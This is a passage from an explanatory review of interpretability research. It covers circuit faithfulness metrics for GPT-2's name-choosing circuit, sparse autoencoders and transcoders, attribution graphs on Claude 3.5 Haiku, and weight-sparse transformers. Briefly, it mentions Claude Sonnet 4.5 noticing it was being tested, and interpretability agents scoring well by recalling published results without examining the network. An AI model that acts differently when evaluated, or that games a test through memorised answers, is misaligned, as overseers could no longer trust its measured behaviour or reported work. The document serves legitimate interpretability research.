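To test whether the circuit was sufficient, the team mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages from the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of it. Each head in the circuit also accounted for at least 1% of the logit difference once the team had removed a suitable set of other heads.

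Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the general idea that the model rules out the repeated name, although they admitted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

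Much of the computation remained unexplained. The study left the MLP layers running and didn't try to explain them, yet the model could not do the task when the researchers removed all the MLPs after the first. They didn't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads produce positional information. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also pointed out that a list of 26 heads, each with 64 channels, is a very complex explanation of a very simple behavior.

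### How the score depends on the test

The 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as well as on the circuit itself. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. This fits the complaint in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, that ad hoc evaluations make progress hard to measure.

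Miller and colleagues repeated the IOI test with small changes. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was not statistically significant when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. Ablating a head at every position in the sentence, instead of only at the positions outside the circuit, also lowered the score. Using a larger set of reference sentences raised it, as did changing the order of the two names. Depending on the combination of choices, scores ranged from below zero to above 100%.

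Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues ran the test that best matched the original description, ablating the connections outside the circuit at the positions that the circuit specifies. The median score was well over 100%. The circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did, so it was missing something that normally lowers the score.

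Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different tasks. With mean ablation over sentences where the next word should be a name, the circuit only has to choose between names. Zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that produce it. Neither choice is wrong, but they give "the circuit for IOI" different meanings.

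This is easier to see in tiny transformers whose weights researchers compile from a known program. One such network outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are an x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection looks essential, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection looks useless. An earlier benchmark scored three automatic search methods against the circuit found by zero ablation, although all three relied on resampling, so they seemed to miss parts of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using resampling and made all three methods work on connections, each recovered it perfectly.

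### Errors that cancel

Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit has 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%, even though it recovers 50% on the first sentence and 300% on the second. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 175%.

For the IOI circuit, averaging the percentages gives a substantially higher score than Wang and colleagues' method. The scores for single sentences also vary widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A percentage can become that large when the full model rates the two names almost equally likely, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. This is a serious failing for complete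 reverse-engineering, because an account of a mechanism should hold every time the mechanism runs.

Parts that work against a behavior cause a related problem, because an explanation that leaves out both helpful and harmful parts can score better than one that leaves out less. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but further tests easily showed that it was incomplete.

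Causal scrubbing has the same weakness. Redwood Research warned that a hypothesis that ignores inhibiting parts can seem to explain all of a model's performance. Scrubbing also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. Random swaps sometimes help a model by breaking up errors that would otherwise add together.

### Self-repair

Removing a part can fail to show its importance because other parts compensate, an effect called self-repair. Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, which normally write the answer, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name instead, and the team labelled the eight strongest of these backup name movers. Before the removal, only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers, and one of the others had seemed to copy the subject of the sentence, which is the wrong answer.

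They suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step so that the network learns to work without any one of them. They didn't test this idea.

A test of necessity alone would have made the name movers seem almost irrelevant, and a circuit can pass a test of sufficiency without including the backups. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. If the model kept working and the circuit didn't, the circuit was missing a backup head.

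The 26-head circuit did well on this test when researchers chose the heads at random or removed one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some that produced a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly. Nobody could try every combination, since 26 heads alone allow about 67 million. The damaging ones they found mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern.

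### Stricter tests

Miller and colleagues recommended that researchers test a circuit defined as a set of connections by ablating connections, state the exact procedure and task, and report the worst cases as well as the average. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) introduced statistical tests for three requirements: that a circuit preserves the model's behavior, that the behavior is localized in it, and that it contains nothing superfluous. Of the six published circuits in the study, one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the last test. For two others, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

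Other proposals make the test harder to pass. Redwood Research suggested letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change the score most, which should expose any inhibiting part that the hypothesis leaves out. The group had not worked out how to do this when the opponent divides the network differently.

Researchers can also check that the output changes when it should. In an interchange intervention, they swap in an activation that should change the answer, make the same change in their explanation, and compare the results. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not change the answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a general theory for these tests, in which a good explanation is a simplified algorithm that remains faithful to the network's low-level details.

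In 2025, Gao described a stricter version of mean ablation, used on circuits in weight-sparse transformers. It takes its averages from the full range of training text rather than from sentences written for the task, so the substitute values no longer contain hints such as "a name comes next". He still considered this weaker than full causal scrubbing, and wrote that every existing method scored zero on the strictest measures anyone had devised.

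The researcher who regretted trusting the scrubbing scores proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. Researchers would search for high-scoring explanations but count the project a success only if an explanation let them do something new, such as construct inputs that fool the model. The sentences that repeat both names are a small example of such inputs.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI as a test case, partly because GPT-2 small gets some of the sentences wrong. The model was right on 79.7% of the sentences, well below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported when it only had to choose between two names. An explanation of the task should account for the failures too.

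The circuit is also now so well known that it is less useful for testing AI agents that do interpretability research. An agent that can recall the published circuit could score well without examining the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's language model GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and refers to the published work, wrongly attributing that work to Anthropic.

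## Replacing a model's activity with explained features

Attention heads and neurons are awkward units for explaining a model because superposition can give each one several unrelated functions. Many researchers therefore first split the model's activations into features, then replace the original activations with those features. The resulting increase in the model's loss measures how much the features miss.

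### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder describes each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder takes a list of activations, x, from one place in the model and estimates how strongly each direction is present. A decoder then rebuilds x from those estimates. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

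z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

where z is the list of strengths, x̂ is the reconstruction, W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_pre and b_enc are lists of constants. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, although nothing guarantees that the model itself uses them as units. The dictionary is much longer than x. In GPT-2 small, for example, x has 768 activations, and some of the autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained on it had 131,072 features.

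Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. This term penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild x from hundreds of features on every word, and the result would be no easier to read than the original activations.

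The penalty also teaches the autoencoder to underestimate the strength of every feature. Suppose one feature is present with strength 1, its direction has length 1, and λ is 0.2. If the autoencoder outputs the correct strength, the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is 0.2. If it outputs 0.9, the error adds 0.01 but the penalty falls to 0.18, for a lower total of 0.19. Gao's team at OpenAI avoided this by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to reduce the squared error.

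Features in large dictionaries also tend to stop activating during training. When the team took no countermeasures, up to 90% of them did. The team reduced this to 7% in its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features.

A dictionary of features can reconstruct a model's activations well and still be useless as an explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could hold a separate direction for every possible set of activations. It would reconstruct each set perfectly with a single active feature but reveal no structure.

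### Converting lost performance into training compute

To test whether an autoencoder preserves the information the model uses, researchers run the model on text, replace x with x̂ at one layer, and run the later layers from there. Reconstruction error alone is an inadequate test because it counts all inaccuracies alike, while the model's output may depend heavily on a small part of x and hardly at all on the rest.

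The autoencoder with 16 million features read activations from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 large language model. The activations came from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to, five-sixths of the way through the network. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on loss recovered, the usual measure, with zero ablation as the baseline. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

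Both figures are correct. The more an ablation damages the model, the higher the loss recovered, and setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed. If the full loss were 2.0 and the ablated loss 12.0, for example, an autoencoder that raised the loss to 2.18 would still score 98.2%. The 0.18 increase matters because loss falls slowly as training compute rises, and a small improvement near the end of training can take most of the total compute.

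Gao and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the compute needed to train a model with the same loss. This measure doesn't depend on a choice of ablation, and it gives a sense of scale because researchers know roughly what a model trained with a tenth of the compute can do. A result of one tenth doesn't mean that the autoencoder explains a tenth of GPT-4, and the measure doesn't identify which abilities the model lost.

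The GPT-4 figure dates from June 2024 and applies to one layer and passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A much smaller model gave a similar result. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) inserted a sparse autoencoder into the residual stream of Pythia 160M, an open model with about 160 million weights. This raised the loss to roughly that of a version of Pythia saved after 10% of its training data.

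Paulo and Belrose also tried a transcoder, which has the same design as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It can therefore take over the layer's computation instead of only describing its activations. With a transcoder in place of one MLP, Pythia performed about as well as it had after 25% of its training. The estimates are rough because Pythia's loss on the test prompts did not fall steadily during training. This drop in performance came from replacing a single layer, and they expected that rewriting every MLP at once would probably make the model unusable.

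### Predicting activations from explanations

A dictionary could pass the reconstruction test even if people could not understand any of its features. Gao's team reported that many of the feature activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not fit one clear meaning. A stricter test replaces the activations with the values predicted from written explanations of the features.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used language models to write explanations of neurons, then had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from its explanation. They scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. According to Gao and colleagues, this score depended too much on recall, the share of real activations that the explanation predicts, and too little on precision, the share of predicted activations that are real. For example, one feature was active at the end of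 "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" still scored well.

The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Measuring precision also takes a lot of work, because someone has to check that the feature stays inactive across large amounts of other text.

Gao's team tried a kind of explanation that takes less compute, a list of short word patterns with blanks. A program takes a passage that activates a feature, finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature at half strength or more, and tests which words in that ending can be blanked out. The patterns can describe only simple features. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

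The researchers then replaced the features' activations in one layer of GPT-2 small with the values that the patterns predicted. The model performed better than it would have with explanations of word pairs alone, and the results improved with larger dictionaries and fewer active features. Word pairs are a weak baseline, since they capture very little of what even a small language model learns.

Paulo and Belrose ran a similar test in January 2025 with explanations in ordinary English. Their transcoder for Pythia's sixth layer had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. The test had four steps:

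1. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a one-sentence explanation.
2. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, reads the explanation and a new passage and rates from zero to ten how active the feature should be on the last token.
3. The ratings for all the features, after some adjustment, replace the transcoder's real activations.
4. Pythia continues from there, and the researchers measure its loss.

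The unadjusted ratings made Pythia perform as if it had barely been trained, because Llama predicted activity far too often. On a given token, about 999 features in every 1,000 are inactive. Llama recognized only about 80% of the inactive features, which implies around 6,500 false alarms. Even if it had recognized 99%, it would have raised about 330 false alarms, ten times the number of active features.

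Paulo and Belrose corrected for this by rescaling each feature's ratings so that, over many passages, they were zero, low and high about as often as the real activations. The correction removed most of the false alarms, but it also removed many correct predictions. With all the features simulated, Pythia's loss matched that of a version trained on 10% to 15% of the data. Setting the MLP's output to zero gave a similar loss, so the explanations contributed almost nothing. When the researchers simulated randomly chosen features instead of the ones with the best explanations, the result was worse than setting the output to zero.

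A more accurate correction did beat zeroing. The researchers expected they could get one by simulating ten times as many passages, but the 10,000 they had already simulated required about 327 million separate predictions.

The low score may partly reflect the simulator, since a stronger model than Llama 3 8B might get more from the same explanation. Paulo and Belrose mostly blamed the explanations, which described when a feature is active but not how it differs from similar features. They suggested writing explanations from pairs of features that are easy to confuse. In December 2025, Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 study, still named simulation without loss of performance as a goal for the field.

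### Tracing a single answer

Researchers at Anthropic asked for less coverage of inputs in return for an account of how features lead to one particular answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

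ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(1) is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) is the table of weights that turns them into output at layer ℓ. The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an experimental 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024.

They first replaced all the MLPs at once. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. To leave out easy prompts, they tested only those that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary text.

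A match of 50% is too low for studying individual answers, so the researchers made a separate version for each prompt. At every layer, they measured what the features failed to reproduce and added it back as a correction. They also copied the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each token) from the original model. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but the correction guarantees this, so the match is no evidence that the features explain the answer.

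From this version they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which they call error nodes. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two features on this prompt. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see exactly where that input came from. Error nodes have no incoming edges, and any trail that leads back to one ends there.

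Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas. The Texas features and features for capitals then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested the two-step account on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

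### How much of the answer a graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of an answer the features explain. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, giving more weight to more influential nodes. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the answer starts at the prompt rather than at error nodes.

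The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because small gaps compound across steps. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of three steps, and 80% of the input to each step comes from explained sources. The completeness score is 80%, but the replacement score is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is the share of the influence that can be traced back to the prompt.

For one example prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate ordinary transcoder for each layer, completeness was similar, at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. Ordinary transcoders produce longer paths, which probably explains much of the difference in replacement. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for instance, one path had seven consecutive steps representing Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed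 into features at the first layer.

This shortcut makes the graph easier to read but may misrepresent the model. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen activated features for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph does not show it.

The scores also refer to full graphs, which can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Before reading a graph, researchers remove the nodes with little influence on the answer and count them as unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The simplified diagrams in the published case studies leave out even more, and the team did not measure how much of the answer those diagrams explain.

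Neither score tests whether the original model works the way the graph depicts. To check this, Ameisen's team made the same change to activations in the original model and in the version built from features, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries did not help, and they were less accurate about the size of the effects. The graphs were better at ranking influences. Their estimates of how strongly one feature affects another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

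### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said this share was hard to measure precisely, and it depends on their own judgment of what was satisfying. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those they believed they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

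Some failures come from error nodes. In one case, a user scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request for malware that searches for passwords, and Claude refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognized the request. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Safety researchers would especially want to understand such cases.

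Other failures come from reusing the model's attention patterns without explaining them. When the model read "Aunt Sally" and later continued "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph showed that it had copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not how it had found the right place. Earlier research on induction heads did explain that step. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the option that read 1945, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. Anthropic has since published a method for tracing attention patterns back to features.

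The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though the model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude confidently invents an answer, a researcher has to notice which features should have been active but weren't.

Others have since used the method. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs, including the error nodes, for models that already have trained transcoders. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* (ICLR 2026), researchers built graphs for the steps in a model's written reasoning and trained a classifier to detect mistakes from the graphs' structure. The structure was highly predictive of mistakes, but the patterns that indicated them differed between kinds of reasoning. Such a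 classifier can be useful even if nobody understands the graphs, so its accuracy doesn't show that they are complete.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched directly for the part of a model that, for a given size, best reproduces the model's full output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next words. This suggests that matching the model's top answer, as in Anthropic's 50% test, may require much less of the computation than matching all the probabilities that affect its loss.

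### What the unexplained error contains

Part of the error consists of features that the dictionary is too small to hold. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has noted that larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error. If this were the only cause, researchers could eventually remove the error by training ever larger dictionaries.

But the GPT-4 study suggests that larger dictionaries alone won't be enough. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts reconstruction error from the number of features and the number active at once. The formula fitted much better when it included some error that would remain however large the dictionary was. It implies that this floor is about 20% of the variation in the activations with 32 active features, and about 17% with 256. These are extrapolations from one method on one model. The researchers had not expected a floor,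 and suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure or unstructured noise.

They also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error. Anthropic's results were consistent with this. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active on an average token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with three times as many features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active.

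Larger dictionaries also make some features harder to use. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, because the dictionary had divided "say 'during'" into many narrower features. Larger dictionaries divided it more finely. A general feature can also stop being active on cases that a narrower one covers, so that it represents something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". Researchers then have to regroup the features by hand.

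A feature's label can be wrong even if the feature itself is accurate. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition features by running Claude on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some labels that had seemed right from example texts were wrong. They had thought one feature meant that a sum ends in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most features have no complete list of inputs to check against. The researchers expected their labels to be much less accurate for features such as the many slightly different ones involved in refusing a request.

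Sparse autoencoders also find features that look interpretable in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One likely reason is that text itself has structure. A random network still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active only on certain words. Interpretable features in a trained model are therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned, unless researchers compare them with features from a random network.

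How much the remaining error matters depends on the claim. Researchers can show that a mechanism exists by finding and testing it, but they can't rule one out while it might be hidden in the error. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude writes rhyming couplets, it sometimes chooses the rhyming word before it starts the second line. They saw features for the planned word in about half the poems. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead or their dictionary lacked the features.

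### The dispute over reconstruction error

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, argues against judging research by how much error remains. The company's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to make any activation readable. They compared designs by how accurately each reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, and the designs improved. But six months after Anthropic's influential first results with the method in 2023, the team felt they had learned little about whether their hope was realistic. They thought perfect reconstruction would be fantastic but was very unlikely, and they couldn't say what reducing the error without eliminating it would let anyone do.

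The team learned more from proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal. They had predicted that a classifier using a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. Other researchers found that autoencoders worked better overall for detecting personal information, though not on English text alone.

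Autoencoders did help the team find things they hadn't been looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows anything about a person or place. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, a dataset built for the purpose usually worked better. For example, Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from noticing that it was being tested. Researchers found a single direction by comparing two prompts, and subtracting it from the model's activations worked best. Autoencoder features did no better. DeepMind reduced its research on autoencoders as part of a wider move to pragmatic interpretability.

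These results are good evidence that lowering an autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't reliably make the autoencoder more useful. The error still matters for complete reverse-engineering, because a large error is enough to show that an account is incomplete. Google DeepMind also cited the error's persistence as a reason to think that complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach.

Leo Gao replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He agreed that research needs regular feedback from measurements, but thought that ambitious interpretability already had it. He favored explanation simulation and causal scrubbing as measures, and didn't defend reconstruction error on its own. An infinite dictionary with no structure would fail the simulation test, because nobody could write a useful explanation for each of its features. He expected researchers to find flaws in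 these measures and replace them. He pointed out that research on AI capabilities has advanced quickly without an exact definition of general intelligence.

The compute-equivalent loss from his 2024 study partly answers DeepMind's question about what a nonzero error means, because it puts lost performance on a common scale for comparing methods. But it doesn't show whether an autoencoder will help with a particular task, which is what DeepMind most wanted to know.

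Gao regarded Anthropic's circuit tracing as part of the same ambitious program, though it gives up some rigor to reach much larger models. He also thought that few researchers want to write papers that use stricter tests, because their results may look no more impressive than older ones that passed an easier test. He proposed that the field give more credit for rigor.

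## Making circuits small by changing or splitting the weights

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing between "Mary" and "John" has only 26 attention heads, but each head contains nearly 200,000 weights. Counting heads therefore gives little idea of how much a person would have to check. A finer measure is the number of connections in the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed accuracy on a fixed task on its own.

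In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare language models. They made the nodes of a circuit as small as possible, so each node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a single channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel is a circuit with three nodes and two edges. Circuits usually had to reach a loss of 0.15, in natural logarithms, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

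Researchers have tried to reduce the number of edges by training new networks with few connections and by splitting the weights of ordinary trained networks into simpler pieces.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao's team at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights remained in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough. A neuron with so few connections can't read from or write to many channels, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across them.

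The researchers left one table dense. It adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. For each task, a program pruned the model to find a small circuit:

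1. It gave every node a switch, with the same setting at every position in every prompt.
2. Where a switch was off, it replaced the node's activation with the node's average over the training text.
3. It adjusted the switches to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for every node still switched on.
4. It kept just enough nodes to reach the target loss.

On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. Part of this reduction comes from counting edges, because nearly every weight in a dense model is nonzero and its circuits therefore include an edge for almost every pair of nodes that could be connected. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead in small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of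 three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was modest.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether their circuits were necessary. When they ablated the nodes in a circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task dropped severely.

In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero shrank the circuits but made the model worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better. The team struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

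### A circuit for closing strings

A Python string can start with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The sparse model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, the number that determines how much attention a token attracts. It uses the second neuron's output as its value, the information to be copied.
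3. At the end of the string, the head multiplies each key by a query, which here is roughly a positive constant. The opening mark has the largest key, so it receives most of the attention.
4. The head copies the value from the opening mark to the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

Attention is proportional to the exponential of the query times the key. Suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of ten other tokens. The opening mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or 94%, of the attention.

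The researchers checked the claim about the query by fixing the query at a constant for all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The constant therefore describes the query well, but not exactly.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The account is therefore close to complete for this task but leaves out what the same parts do elsewhere.

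The circuit for closing brackets made it possible to predict the model's mistakes. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. A second head uses a high average as a sign that the list is nested and needs two closing brackets. If this is right, the model should close only one bracket after a long nested list, because the extra tokens lower the average. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake. Both predictions were correct for the full sparse model, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Using the explanation to find new failures is stronger evidence for it than a high score on the original prompts.

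These were among three circuits the team chose because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit is already harder to separate from the rest of the model. Its six main channels have 283 edges to other parts, and additional channels and neurons the team left out of the description have another 1,217.

### When pruning changes the circuit

A pruned circuit can do a task in a way that the full model does not. Drori showed this by pruning a sparse model on a nonsense task, in which "when leo went to the woods," should be followed by "is" and the same sentence about Rita should be followed by "when". The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she" as the answers, needed about 10 nodes.

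Pruning also changed what individual parts did. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name in the sentence. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every token, and it got the right answer because its remaining value channels were active almost only on names. Another node identified questions in a pruned circuit but not in the full model.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, which means it was not relying on the second rule. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it and got almost all of these same-gender sentences wrong. Which rule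 a circuit used varied with the random starting point of the pruning.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero because that gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao's team set them to their average values. He thought using averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for even the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. His results are evidence against the pruning method, but not against training with sparse weights. They also show that circuit size is a poor target by itself, because a program that optimizes only for small, accurate circuits can find ones the model doesn't use.

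Gao's team acknowledged that its circuits would not pass full causal scrubbing. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition described a similar problem. A program that can delete any nodes can choose deletions whose errors cancel, and so reach almost any result. The researcher suggested letting an opponent choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to delete. A circuit that still works after those deletions is less likely to depend on errors that happen to cancel.

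### Testing one weight at a time

A pruned circuit explains only a few weights on one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short description could identify when a single weight matters across all of a model's usual text.

For each weight, they set it to zero and found the positions in the text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions, such as one that is true at the words "import" and "from". They then applied two checks:

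- Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when they restore the weight only where the description is true. It had to be at least 75%.
- Inverse is the share that disappears when they restore the weight only where the description is false. It had to be at most 25%.

Suppose the model's loss is 2.000, and setting one weight to zero raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only at positions where the description is true lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 90%. If restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.009, the inverse is 10%, and the description passes. The researchers also rejected any description that was true at more than half of all positions.

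The pass rates depended heavily on how much new text they used:

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column counts a weight only if its average score on the new samples was reliably high. (The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models.) All the figures leave out weights that are exactly zero.

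The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing because it remained when the researchers changed the threshold, the number of candidates and the language model that wrote the descriptions. The absolute rates are less certain, since changing the language model moved them by up to about 30 percentage points. Weights with larger effects were more likely to pass, and roughly a quarter of them did in the sparse models.

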